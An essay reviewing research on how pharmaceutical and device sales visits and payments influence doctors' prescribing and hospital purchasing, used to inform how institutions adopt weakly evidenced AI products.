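# How vendor sales relationships shape institutional adoption of weakly evidenced AI

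## How sales visits work, and when the evidence for an AI system is weak

Most public institutions that use artificial intelligence (AI) bought it from a company, often knowing little about the product beyond what the company told them. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of AI sales to US public agencies, points out that government officials have to commit to a system when they buy it, and that most of their information comes from the vendor.

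Medicine has a much older version of this kind of selling. Drug companies send representatives to doctors' offices to promote products in person, a practice the industry calls detailing. *Following the Script* (Fugh-Berman and Ahari, 2007) puts US spending on detailing at more than $4.8 billion in 2000. Pharmacies record what each doctor prescribes, so researchers can measure how the visits affect prescribing. AI purchases leave far fewer records, so it helps to study drug sales first.

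### What the seller knows, and who decides

A drug company knows how all its trials came out, and an AI company knows what data it trained its model on and where the model failed in testing. The buyer usually knows much less, which economists call information asymmetry. Their standard worry is the "market for lemons", named after American slang for a bad used car. If buyers cannot tell good products from bad, they will pay only what an average product is worth, so makers of good products cannot recover their costs and bad products come to dominate the market.

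Sellers publish their flattering results and withhold the rest, as *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) points out, although in theory makers of good products could publish proof of quality and buyers could then infer that sellers who published none had worse products. In the paper's experiment, participants chose in each round whether to hand a decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. With no information about quality, they used the systems too little when poor ones were rare and too much when poor ones were common. Even partial disclosure can help a lot. Showing participants each system's accuracy, but not how well it would generalise, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. With full information, they still handed over only about 58% of decisions when they could see systems that were right 90% of the time. However,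 the accuracy scores in the experiment were true and the experimenters decided which ones to show, whereas vendors decide which of their own scores to publish.

The buyer also knows things the seller does not. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper on software that flags struggling students, describes vendors who know the model's inputs and targets, and institutions that know their students and advisers. According to the paper, the contract between them keeps each side's knowledge out of the other's decisions.

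An expert intermediary is a person whose recommendation steers a purchase that someone else pays for. Grennan, Myers and colleagues use the term for doctors in *No Free Lunch?*. Patients and insurers pay for the drug, but the company has to win over only the prescriber. A surgeon who prefers a certain implant or a school superintendent who likes a certain chatbot plays the same role.

### The visit, step by step

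Most of what outsiders know about what happens during a sales visit comes from former representatives. Ahari is one, and his co-author is a physician who studies drug marketing. *Draining and Constraining Agency*, a book chapter on drug sales, draws on several more memoirs and interviews.

Drug companies use prescription records to choose which doctors their representatives visit. Data companies buy these records, without patients' names, from pharmacies and match them to a national file of physicians. In the mid-2000s the largest of these data companies had records on about 70% of prescriptions filled in US community pharmacies. Drug companies then rank doctors from one to ten by how much they prescribe. Representatives ignore low prescribers, except specialists, who write few prescriptions themselves but start patients on drugs that family doctors renew for years.

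The representative then builds a relationship with the physician. He looks around the office for personal items such as a family photograph, a tennis racquet or a Russian novel, asks about them, and later enters the answers in a database. Ahari's trainers told him to remember at dinner, "The physician is eating with a friend. You are eating with a client."

Sales representatives bring meals for the staff as much as for the doctor, because receptionists and nurses control who gets in to see the doctor. Small gifts serve a similar purpose. Michael Oldani, a drug representative who later became an anthropologist, gave out cards with the name of his antibiotic on the back, good for ten free coffees at a hospital's coffee cart, and met his sales quota.

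Free samples get drug representatives into doctors' offices and start patients on the company's drug. A patient who does well on a sample almost always gets a prescription for the same drug, and samples are usually of the most expensive drugs. Oldani describes representatives moving competitors' samples to the back of the closet and putting their own at eye level.

When a doctor claimed to care only about data, Ahari would hand over a selected study, pretend not to understand it, and ask the doctor to explain it. The doctor's explanation in effect became the sales pitch, because Ahari would then ask the doctor to try the drug in the situations it described.

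The same pharmacy records later show whether the visit worked. One former company liaison, who covered just over a dozen specialists, said that whenever one of them prescribed less than he wanted, he offered that specialist an unrestricted research grant of $10,000 or $20,000, and prescriptions followed.

These accounts come from insiders, some of whom had fallen out with the industry. Ahari also testified in litigation over a state ban on selling prescription data. The number of US sales representatives fell from 105,000 in 2006 to 60,000 in 2013, according to *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals*, and some visits now happen by video. But Bhadraj and Mangalasserri (2026) reviewed 23 studies and policy documents in *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* and concluded that direct contact with representatives remains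 central.

### Three ways a visit can change a decision

A sales visit may teach the doctor something true. Huang, Shum and Tan (2018), in *Is pharmaceutical detailing informative?*, tested this with Crestor, a cholesterol drug that was contraindicated for elderly and Asian patients, meaning that doctors should not give it to them. If visits only pushed the drug, doctors who received them should prescribe more of it to everybody, but if visits informed, those doctors should steer it away from the two groups. The data were strongly inconsistent with pure persuasion. *Measuring the Informative and Persuasive Roles of Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* separates the two effects by looking at markets where several companies sell the same chemical. It treats information as being about the chemical, whoever sells it, and persuasion as being about the brand.

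The second way is to persuade through selective evidence, which can mislead even when each statement is accurate. *Medicines Information* describes a study of 1,692 promotions to family doctors in Canada, the United States and France, which found the minimum information needed for patient safety in only 2% of them. In Vancouver and Montreal, representatives mentioned contraindications in 14% of visits and serious adverse events in 5%, according to *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes*. These findings are hard to reconcile with the Crestor result. Crestor, a controversial drug, may have been unusual, or visits may inform doctors about one well-known risk and leave out most others. Doctors are aware of the problem. In one survey of 2,608 physicians, cited by Fugh-Berman and Ahari, about three quarters found representatives' information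 useful, but only 9% thought it very accurate.

The third way is obligation, which doesn't depend on information. Malmendier and Schmidt (2012), in *You Owe Me*, isolated it in a laboratory experiment. A decision maker on a fixed wage chose one of two products for a client. The products were simple lotteries, so anyone could see which was better. Before the choice, one of the two producers could give the decision maker a small sum. The producer did not yet know how good its own product would be, so the gift could not signal quality. Players changed partners every round, so the gift carried no promise of future business. Even when the giver's product was plainly worse, almost half of the decision makers chose it, compared with fewer than 10% when gifts were impossible.

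In the experiment, a gift from the maker of a much worse product influenced participants only when they were spending someone else's money. Telling the client about the gift changed nothing, and tripling its size reduced the share favouring the giver from 68% to 50%. The participants were students playing for small stakes (740 of them in Munich, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *You owe me* (2017)), so the results may not apply to a hospital committee. But the experiment does show that a gift can influence a choice through obligation alone. Field data cannot easily show this because real sales visits combine gifts with product information.

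People also see the effect more readily in others. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry* (Fickweiler, Fickweiler and Urbach, 2017) cites a survey of 105 trainee doctors in which 61% believed that industry gifts did not influence their own prescribing, while 16% believed the same of other physicians.

The right remedy depends on which of the three is at work. If visits inform people, banning them takes that information away. Independent evidence, such as visits from educators with nothing to sell (academic detailing), can correct a one-sided account. It may do little about a sense of debt, where the obvious remedy is to refuse the gift.

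### How an institution buys AI

A doctor can write a prescription in a minute and a different one for the next patient, but an institution usually buys an AI system in several steps. It typically sees a demonstration, perhaps runs a pilot (a small trial), puts the choice to a committee, signs a contract, connects the product to its own computers and, some years later, decides whether to renew. Many purchases skip a step or follow a different order.

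In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) followed one large purchase. In 2023 England's National Health Service (NHS) launched a £21 million programme for 12 regional networks, covering 66 hospital trusts, to buy AI that helps read chest scans. Each network set up a panel of radiologists, technical staff and others, and received four to nine bids. Some panel members said they lacked the confidence to tell the bids apart. The paperwork was long and technical, and little of it addressed local computer systems; a demonstration on those systems might have helped. Some clinicians wanted the supplier they already knew, and independent scoring against written criteria acted as a check on that preference. In the networks studied, 16 suppliers bid and two won all the contracts.

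The programme expected contracts by November 2023. The three networks that the researchers followed most closely signed in March, May and September 2024, partly because losing bidders disputed the results. Each trust then had to fit the tool to its own systems, get its own safety approvals and train its staff. The supplier led the training sessions that the researchers observed. After choosing the tool, trusts tried it on past scans and ran it in "shadow mode", meaning in the background before it went live. By June 2025, 43 of the 66 trusts were using their tool. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* lists tests that a buyer can ask for before it commits, including clinical scenarios that the buyer writes and trial deployments on site.

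Clinicians, purchasing staff, lawyers, data protection officers, finance staff and IT staff all share the decision. This should protect an institution, since buying one of them lunch does not secure the sale. But when Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026) interviewed 55 people at hospitals and companies in four European countries for *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, they heard that vendors often talked directly to the intended users and that even insiders struggled to reconstruct how a purchase had come about. A panel that cannot judge the bids may well rely on the one colleague who knows a supplier. Some products never go before a panel. *Fairness Theatre* lists cheap purchases below the review threshold, subscriptions, and donations as ways AI features quietly enter public institutions.

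Buying AI differs even more from prescribing after the sale. A hospital that wants to change supplier has to repeat the integration, approvals and training, so it can end up keeping a poor system even after evidence shows that it is poor. The vendor can also update the model, whereas a pill's formula stays the same, and the test results in the bid then describe an older version. In *Understanding the integration of artificial intelligence in healthcare organisations and systems*, a Canadian interview study, respondents agreed that purchasing rules which focus on the initial price no longer suit AI.

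### A ladder of evidence

How much a buyer should trust a product depends on who tested it, where, and what they measured. The main kinds of test can be roughly ranked by the strength of the evidence they provide.

| Rung | What happens | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test | The company runs the model on data it has chosen | Whether it works anywhere else |
| External validation | People other than the developer test it on data from places that played no part in building it | Whether it helps once staff use it |
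| Prospective study | Researchers follow it on new cases as they arrive | Whether the system caused any improvement |
| Randomised trial with outcomes that matter | Chance decides who gets the system, and researchers count results such as deaths or readmissions | Whether the result holds in a different setting, or after an update |

Outside medicine the outcomes change (weapons found, pupils who stay in school) and the ladder stays much the same.

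Many AI products have little published evidence behind them. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for published studies of 173 radiology products on sale in Europe up to March 2023. They found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66% of the products. For 31%, they found a study of something beyond technical performance and accuracy, such as whether the tool changed a radiologist's judgement or a patient's treatment. Only 45% of the newer papers were independent of the vendor. European law requires clinical evidence before a product goes on sale, but buyers cannot see that evidence.

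Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the public summaries for 691 devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. Nearly half of the summaries gave no study design, six reported a randomised trial and three reported patient outcomes. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) covered devices up to December 2025 and linked 34 of them to registered trials, 32 of which had industry sponsors.

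The figure in that last title is probably too low, because it includes only trials linked in FDA summaries. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review with searches up to January 2026, found 54 randomised trials of healthcare AI, of which 40 were positive and one was negative. Many measured diagnostic accuracy, whether patients kept to their treatment, or similar outcomes. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found good evidence that such systems change what clinicians do, but much weaker evidence that they change what happens to patients.

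An AI system is weakly evidenced when an institution buys it without good independent evidence that it works in the setting where people will use it. A product tested only by its developer always qualifies. A product with a good trial can also qualify if the trial took place in a large teaching hospital and the buyer is a small rural one, so the label depends on the purchase as much as on the product.

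A product with weak evidence may still work. Three quarters of those 54 trials came out well, and some of the systems that nobody has tested properly would presumably do well too, but the buyer cannot tell which. In a National Academy of Medicine commentary, *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI*, Estiri (2026) asks hospitals whether they can check a vendor's claims on their own patients. A hospital that cannot will keep relying on the vendor's word after the contract starts.

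## Drug company payments and what doctors prescribe

To measure how a seller's attention changes a buyer's choices, researchers need records of who got the attention and what they chose afterwards, and American medicine has both. Drug and device makers must report almost every payment and meal they give a doctor, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, publishes what each doctor prescribes to its patients. Dozens of studies have combined these records, and nearly all of them found that doctors paid by a company prescribe more of its drug. It is harder to work out how much of the difference the payments caused, because companies choose whom to pay.

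### What companies have to report

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which Congress passed in 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act, requires drug companies to report their payments to physicians. Nationwide reporting began in August 2013, and the government put the first records online in September 2014, in a database called Open Payments. According to MedCity News, the reporting threshold is $10. In 2021 the law expanded to cover payments to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other clinicians. Each record lists the recipient, the date, value and type of the payment, and up to five related products.

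Open Payments records research payments and ownership stakes separately from general payments, the category for meals, travel, gifts, and speaking and consulting fees. Research accounts for more than half of the money, according to *Trends in Research Payments From Industry to Dermatologists*. Studies of prescribing mostly cover general payments, which tend to come with a sales pitch.

Sayed, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Industry Payments to US Physicians by Specialty and Product Type*, added up these payments from August 2013 to the end of 2022. Companies gave $12.1 billion to 826,313 physicians, 57% of those eligible. Counting doctors who received nothing, the median was $48 for the whole period. Among orthopaedic surgeons the median was $1,187, while the top 0.1% averaged $4.8 million each. Payments related to Xarelto, a blood thinner, came to $176 million, the most for any drug, though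 a surgical robot accounted for more. The totals leave out royalties and free samples.

For most doctors, a payment is a meal. Marquardt and Ryan (2023) found in *The Role of Information in Pharmaceutical Advertising* that half of all reported meals cost between $11 and $19. They count each meal as a sales visit because a representative normally talks about a drug while the doctor eats. Open Payments is therefore a fairly good log of sales visits, although it misses visits without food. For the same reason, most studies of payments cannot separate the effect of the meal from the effect of the sales talk.

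### Linking payments to prescriptions

Open Payments lists doctors by name and address, while Medicare files prescriptions under a national identification number, so researchers first match names to numbers. Marquardt and Ryan matched 94% of the doctors. Researchers then divide the doctors who might prescribe a drug into paid and unpaid groups and compare how much of it each group prescribes, often as a share of all prescriptions for that type of drug. They adjust for recorded differences, such as specialty and years in practice. Many also check whether doctors who receive more payments prescribe more (a dose-response relationship) and whether the increase comes after the payment, as they would expect if payments influence prescribing.

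The best-known study of this kind, *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016), compared how 279,669 physicians used the most-prescribed brand-name drug in each of four classes. The average meal cost less than $20. Doctors who had received just one meal promoting the drug had higher odds of choosing it over its rivals: 18% higher for the statin rosuvastatin (Crestor), 52% and 70% higher for two blood pressure drugs, and 118% higher for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. More meals, and more expensive ones, were associated with still higher prescribing rates.

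Those percentages apply to small shares. Desvenlafaxine made up 0.6% of prescriptions in its class, so an increase of 118% in the odds would take it to roughly 1.3%. The payment data ran from August to December 2013, but the prescription data covered the whole year, so some of the prescriptions came before the meal. DeJong and colleagues described their result as an association, not as cause and effect. According to Fortune (2016), the industry's trade group accused the study of cherry-picking data for a subset of medicines.

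Other researchers found the same pattern in most of their analyses, which weakens the charge of cherry-picking. *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 studies containing 101 analyses, 89 of which found a positive link between payments and prescribing. Every study found at least one such link. All 25 studies that reported testing for a dose-response relationship found some evidence of one, and all nine that examined timing found it consistent with payments influencing prescribing. The review concluded that the relationship is probably causal, but it rated 21 of the 36 studies as at serious risk of bias. Researchers who found no link may also not have published their results.

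An earlier review, *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, 2017), pooled six of its 19 studies and found that contact with companies multiplied the odds of prescribing the promoted drug by about 2.5. None of the 19 studies measured what happened to patients.

Two reviews from 2026 add similar evidence. Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues (2026), in *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, found ten American studies of painkiller prescribing, with 44 comparisons in total. In 38 comparisons, doctors with more industry contact prescribed more or had higher costs. The other six tested restrictions on marketing, and all pointed towards less prescribing. They pooled two studies to estimate extra opioid spending of $4,785 per doctor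 per year, but the two results differed so much that the average is unreliable. Bhadraj and Mangalasserri also report that restrictions reduce prescribing of particular brands. Their sources include opinion surveys, and they state that a review of this type cannot establish causes.

If most of these studies share a flaw, adding more of them does not remove it.

### Companies choose whom to visit

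Paid doctors would prescribe more than unpaid ones even if sales visits had no effect, because companies aim their visits at heavy prescribers. A dose-response relationship does not prove that visits increase prescribing, since the heaviest prescribers probably also get the most visits. Heavy prescribing after a payment can also mislead, because a doctor who prescribed a lot of insulin last year will probably prescribe a lot next year, whether or not a company buys them a meal in between.

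*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* (Inoue, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2021) compared payments to doctors in 2016 with their Medicare prescriptions in 2017. It paired about 51,000 paid doctors with unpaid doctors who were similar in sex, specialty, years in practice and medical school. The paid doctors averaged 134.5 claims for long-acting insulin, and the unpaid doctors averaged 76.8.

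However, two doctors can match on all four characteristics while one has many diabetic patients and the other has few. When Inoue and colleagues returned to the full sample and also adjusted for the total number of diabetes prescriptions each doctor had written in 2016, the gap shrank to 3.9 claims. The change in each doctor's prescribing between the two years gave a similar result, with paid doctors adding 4.4 claims on average and unpaid doctors adding 2.0.

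So more than nine tenths of the original gap may have come from the companies' choice of doctors. But the 3.9 figure could be an underestimate, because payments in 2016 and earlier may already have raised prescribing in 2016, and the adjustment removes that effect along with the effect of targeting. The true effect is presumably between 3.9 and 58 claims, and probably much closer to 3.9.

One way to control for targeting is to compare the same doctor at different times. *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* (Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues, 2023) used this method for four uses of cancer drugs that guidelines discouraged or that cost more without working better. For each new Medicare patient from 2014 to 2019, the researchers checked whether the patient's oncologist had received anything from the drug's maker in the previous year.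 The median amount among paid oncologists ranged from $60 to $156, depending on the drug.

One analysis adjusted only for the year and for differences between patients. The other also gave every doctor a separate baseline, so that it compared patients whom the same doctor saw with and without a recent payment. This removes the influence of anything about the doctor that stays constant, such as training, workplace or a general fondness for new drugs. The table gives the percentage-point difference between the share of patients who got the drug when their doctor had a recent payment and the share who got it when the doctor had none.

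| Drug and use | Adjusting for patients | Within the same doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Denosumab, a bone drug, in a type of prostate cancer where guidelines advise against it | +17.5 | +7.4 |
| Drugs that boost white blood cells, for patients at low risk of the infection they prevent | +5.8 | +0.4 (may be chance) |
| Nab-paclitaxel, where ordinary paclitaxel works as well and costs less | +7.6 | +1.7 |
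| Branded drugs that have a cheaper equivalent | −4.6 | +1.2 (may be chance) |

All four differences shrank in the within-doctor analysis, and two became too small to distinguish from chance. The denosumab result matters most for patients because the drug can cause a fatal drop in calcium and destroy bone in the jaw.

The within-doctor comparison can understate or overstate the effect of payments. It misses lasting influence, since a doctor already persuaded over years of lunches would prescribe the same amount with or without a recent payment. But some doctors may have become interested in denosumab for another reason and only then agreed to see the representative. At least half of the oncologists in the denosumab group also had only one patient there, so they contributed nothing to the 7.4 points.

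Payments were associated with more use of denosumab but not of the drugs that boost white blood cells. The paper suggests that clear guidance may protect doctors. A prominent list of treatments to avoid advises against the white-cell drugs in low-risk patients, while the main guideline on denosumab is harder to interpret. If sellers have the most influence where independent advice is vague, buyers of AI would be vulnerable, because they often have little independent advice.

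### Changes the representative did not choose

Better evidence on cause comes from cases where payments or visits changed for reasons largely unrelated to how much the doctor was prescribing. Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021), in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, tracked doctors' prescribing in the months before and after a payment. Prescribing trends were the same for paid and unpaid doctors before the payment, but the paid doctors prescribed more of the company's drug in the months just after it. If representatives had only been targeting doctors whose prescribing was already rising, the rise would have begun before the payment. An earlier abstract of the paper reported that the link held among patients who changed doctors, which makes it less likely that the link exists only because paid doctors have different patients.

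The largest natural experiment came from hospitals that restricted sales visits. Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, studied 19 teaching hospitals in five states that introduced restrictions between 2006 and 2012. They used difference-in-differences to compare how prescribing changed over time among 2,126 doctors at these hospitals and among 24,593 similar doctors not covered by such a policy. The data included 16 million prescriptions in eight drug classes. Each policy covered a hospital's doctors regardless of what they prescribed, so companies' choice of which doctors to visit cannot easily explain a change in prescribing that followed.

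Before the policies, a drug that companies promoted through visits had on average 19.3% of the prescriptions in its class. Afterwards its share fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to the comparison group, a drop of about 9%. Drugs that companies did not promote this way gained 0.84 points. The effect varied widely by class. I.M. Matters' *Restrictions on drug detailing may lead to less prescribing* (2017) reports falls of more than five points for promoted drugs for insomnia, acid reflux and attention-deficit disorder, but no significant change for diabetes drugs or antipsychotics. Larkin and colleagues estimated that one percentage point of market share is worth about 5% of an average promoted drug's revenue.

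The details of the policy seem to have mattered too. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven hospitals that limited gifts, limited representatives' access to the building, and set up a way to enforce the rules. It changed significantly at only one of the eight hospitals whose policies lacked at least one of those elements. A policy may also fail because doctors do not know what it says. The 2026 review *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, could describe their institution's conflict-of-interest rules.

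The main weakness of the hospital study is that hospitals chose whether and when to restrict visits. A hospital that restricted visits may also have been steering its doctors towards cheaper drugs at the same time, and the estimated effect of the visit policy would then include the effect of that steering.

When an area's main hospital keeps sales representatives out, they have less reason to travel to the area, so nearby doctors in private practice also get fewer visits, for reasons that have little to do with their own prescribing. Economists call this kind of variation an instrument. Grennan and colleagues used one to study a class of heart drugs and found that payments affected some doctors more than others and that companies targeted the doctors who responded most. Estimates from doctors who received visits will therefore overstate how much a visit would affect the doctors whom companies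 skipped.

This evidence strongly suggests that visits and payments have some effect on prescribing. The average effect looks modest, at least for established drugs, and far smaller than the raw difference in prescribing between paid and unpaid doctors.

### The case that visits inform

Drug company visits may change prescribing for the better. A new drug helps only those patients whose doctors know about it, and few doctors have time to read every trial. The company knows the drug and has a reason to tell doctors about it. Even DeJong, who led the study of single meals, warned in an editorial with R. Adams Dudley on the hospital restrictions that there are risks in restricting visits "without replacing the education about novel drugs" that the visits offer (quoted in Psychiatric News, 2017).

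Some of the evidence supports this view. Huang and colleagues' Crestor study found that visits steered doctors away from prescribing the drug to patients who should not take it, and Marquardt and Ryan cite a 2018 study by Shapiro in which visits probably helped doctors learn about the milder side effects of an antipsychotic. Carey and colleagues collected data on how well the drugs in three large classes work and found that payments left the quality of what doctors prescribed largely unchanged. They also found that when five major drugs lost patent protection, doctors whom the maker had paid moved their patients to the cheaper generic version just as quickly as other doctors did. If payments bought loyalty at the patients' expense, one would expect the paid doctors to switch more slowly.

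Grennan and colleagues argue that payments to doctors can offset part of the underuse caused by high drug prices. A company with few competitors sets its price well above the cost of making the drug, so fewer patients take it than would benefit from it. Payments increase prescribing, which in their model moved it closer to the optimal level. Marquardt and Ryan note that the doctors whom companies targeted would otherwise have prescribed less of the drug than average.

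This argument holds only if the product works. If a drug does nothing, the best amount to prescribe is zero, and any promotion that increases prescribing makes matters worse. The same reasoning applies to weakly evidenced AI, except that the buyer does not know whether the product works.

Other findings count against the idea that visits mainly educate doctors. In the cancer study, oncologists who had recently received payments used the same amount or more of the drugs that guidelines advise against, whereas education should have reduced that use. In Agha and Zeltzer's research on blood thinners, which Marquardt and Ryan also cite, visits increased prescribing both to patients for whom guidelines recommended the drug and to those for whom they did not.

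Marquardt and Ryan tested the information defence directly. In their model, a doctor prescribes a drug when its value, *u*, is greater than that of the alternatives:

*u* = *θD* + *μ* − *ψσ*²

*D* is 1 if a representative has visited and 0 otherwise. *μ* is the doctor's estimate of how good the drug is, *σ*² is the doctor's uncertainty about that estimate, and *ψ* measures how much the doctor dislikes uncertainty. The remaining term, *θ*, stands for anything a visit adds that has nothing to do with knowledge, such as goodwill or loyalty to a brand. A visit that informs changes *μ* and *σ*². The doctor revises the estimate like this:

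new *μ* = old *μ* + [*σ*² / (*σ*² + *s*²)] × (what the representative reports − old *μ*)

where *s*² is the amount of noise in the representative's report. The fraction in brackets is close to 1 for a doctor who is very unsure about the drug and close to 0 for one who knows it well. If visits work by informing, they should therefore have the largest effect on doctors with little experience of the drug and on doctors who underrate it. Repeat visits should achieve less and less. Companies should also prefer to visit doctors who have not heard the pitch.

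Marquardt and Ryan tested these predictions on eight drugs launched between 2014 and 2017 for conditions such as diabetes and lung disease. They used the distance from a doctor's office to the nearest teaching hospital with strict conflict-of-interest rules as their instrument. One result fitted the information story. For most of the drugs, a visit made doctors who had never prescribed the drug 13 to 36 percentage points more likely to start, although it was not clear that these doctors responded more than those who had prescribed it before.

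The other predictions did badly. Among doctors who already prescribed a drug, those with more experience of it responded more to a visit, for all eight drugs. Those who already prescribed it more than experts would for similar patients also responded more. Companies also favoured experienced prescribers and kept returning to the same offices. A visit in one year made a visit in the next year 28 to 63 percentage points more likely, depending on the drug. The effect of visits did not fade as the drugs became familiar. For nearly all of them, visits two years after launch had a larger effect on whether doctors prescribed the drug at all than visits in the launch year.

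There are reasons to be careful with these results. A doctor who often prescribes a drug may have patients whom it suits in ways that Medicare's summaries do not show. The instrument is valid only if distance from a strict hospital affects prescribing solely by changing the number of visits, but doctors near a teaching hospital may also learn from its specialists. Some of the estimates also seem implausibly large. One is that a visit made doctors 84 percentage points more likely to prescribe the insulin Toujeo two years after launch. Marquardt and Ryan say that they cannot rule out learning. Still, a company that mainly wanted to inform doctors would be unlikely to make most of its visits to those who already prescribe the drug. Some doctors probably do learn about a new drug from visits, and occasionally about an important risk, but after that, goodwill and familiarity probably account for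 most of the visits' effect on prescribing.

### Whether disclosure changed anything

The Sunshine Act did not ban any payments, but its supporters hoped that publicity would restrain them. *From symbolism to substance*, a study of disclosure laws, explains the reasoning: once regulators, patients and the public can see the payments, companies will become more cautious because excessive payments could damage their reputations.

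Total payments fell slightly, from $1.34 billion to 443,367 physicians in 2014, the first full year of data, to $1.28 billion to 424,417 physicians in 2022, according to Sayed and colleagues. These totals cannot show what would have happened without the law. To estimate that, Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, studied Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had their own disclosure laws. They compared each state with four neighbours that had none, using payments by four large drug companies from 2012 to 2019.

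After the federal law took effect, the number of doctors receiving meals each year fell by nearly 900 more in an average neighbouring state than in Massachusetts, and the result for Minnesota was almost identical. The four companies bought meals for roughly 7,600 doctors per state in an average year. Travel payments showed no clear change in the main analysis. However, each comparison uses only 16 yearly figures. Data from before the law exist only because legal settlements had already forced companies to disclose their payments, so the study compares fuller disclosure with partial disclosure. The law's effect could be larger when compared with complete secrecy.

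In 2021, the Sunshine Act expanded to cover nurse practitioners and physician assistants, which let researchers study whether the law affected prescribing. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these clinicians with physicians, for whom nothing changed that year, using 10 billion prescription claims from 1.25 million clinicians. The share of prescriptions that were generic rose by 0.23 percentage points more among the newly covered clinicians, a difference the researchers consider too small to matter clinically. They also had to adjust for slightly different trends in the two groups before 2021.

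Disclosure had little room to increase generic prescribing, because the newly covered clinicians already prescribed generics about 85% of the time. An average over all drugs could also hide a change in the few that companies promote most heavily. Earlier studies of the law's start in 2013 did find less brand-name prescribing, as Nadeem and colleagues note, but only for certain types of drug and in certain areas.

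Aaron Mitchell, who led both the systematic review and the cancer study, told MedCity News that transparency had not made much of a difference. In Malmendier and Schmidt's laboratory experiment, telling clients about a gift also did not reduce its influence. To use Open Payments, a patient has to know it exists, look up the doctor, judge whether a few lunches matter and perhaps find another doctor. Probably very few patients do all of that. Patients did not have to do anything when teaching hospitals kept representatives out, and prescribing usually changed at the hospitals with full policies and enforcement.

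## Device company payments and what hospitals buy

Device companies paid American physicians $3.62 billion from 2014 to 2017, about 10% more than drug companies did, according to Bergman, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania. They spent more even though a hospital's purchasing department might be expected to resist a seller's influence better than a lone prescriber can. The payments equaled 1.7% of revenue from implantable devices, more than seven times the share that drug companies spent, and more of the money was for training and product development.

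### Why the representative is in the operating room

In *Salespeople in the Surgical Suite* (O'Connor, Pollner and Fugh-Berman, 2016), an interview study with 19 participants, a former representative estimates that a total knee replacement needs eight trays of instruments, each with 30 to 60 pieces of metal. He was often the only person in the room who knew them all. A representative makes sure the right trays arrive, points out each piece to the technicians with a laser pointer, and mostly stays quiet until the surgeon asks a question.

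Some surgeons ask device company representatives for a lot of help during operations. One surgeon fractured a patient's thigh bone while fitting an artificial hip. He had never repaired such a fracture, so he asked the representative to talk him through it. The rules forbid representatives to touch anything, but O'Connor and colleagues cite a survey of 43 representatives in which nine had had physical contact with the patient or the surgical team during an operation, and 38 had given the team spoken instructions.

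According to the same former representative, companies used to drop the devices off and leave. Then one company promised to stay and help, began outselling everybody, and forced the rest to copy it. Hospitals came to depend on this help. Gagliardi, Lehoux and colleagues (2017), in *We can't get along without each other*, interviewed 22 Canadian physicians who implant heart and joint devices. The physicians reported that their hospitals no longer stocked the devices, so sales representatives brought them to each operation. The representatives also trained staff, advised on purchases, solved technical problems and passed on news of recalls. The hospital saves money on storage and training, and in return a salesperson attends most of the operations.

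Doctors who use newer technology describe the same dependence. For *How physician relationships with neurotechnology companies impact clinical practice* (2026), Parsons, Mwobobia and colleagues interviewed 13 American physicians who treat patients with brain stimulators and similar devices. Company representatives had trained 11 of them and recommended a product to seven. One physician pointed out that a drug eventually becomes generic, and doctors can then use and study it without the company's help. Devices often never reach that point, because the company keeps control of the hardware and software.

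The device company representatives who assist in operating rooms usually work on commission. One former representative earned 12.5% of every sale, which came to nearly $600 for an hour-long operation using a $5,000 external frame for broken bones. Another told surgeons that a ceramic hip part, at three times the price, should last longer in young patients, because his company had taught him to say so, though he did not know whether it was true.

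### From a surgeon's preference to a hospital contract

Surgeons choose the device for each operation from those the hospital has under contract, and they also influence which companies get contracts. As with prescribing, an expert chooses the product and someone else, here the hospital, pays for it. Surgeons often don't know the price. O'Connor and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 61% of hospital spending on supplies goes to "physician preference items", products such as joint implants and stents that doctors largely choose for themselves.

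Purchasing staff anticipate these preferences. In *Stakeholder perspectives on scaling up medical device reprocessing*, a vendor of cleaned and reused devices describes buyers who turn a product down because they know their doctors will not use it. Preferences also weaken a hospital's bargaining position, because it can hardly threaten to change supplier if its surgeons refuse to switch. *Association of Cost Savings and Surgical Quality With Single-Vendor Procurement* suggests how much this can cost. Spending on standard spinal implants fell by 24% after a cut to two vendors in 2011, and by another 21% after a cut to one in 2015.

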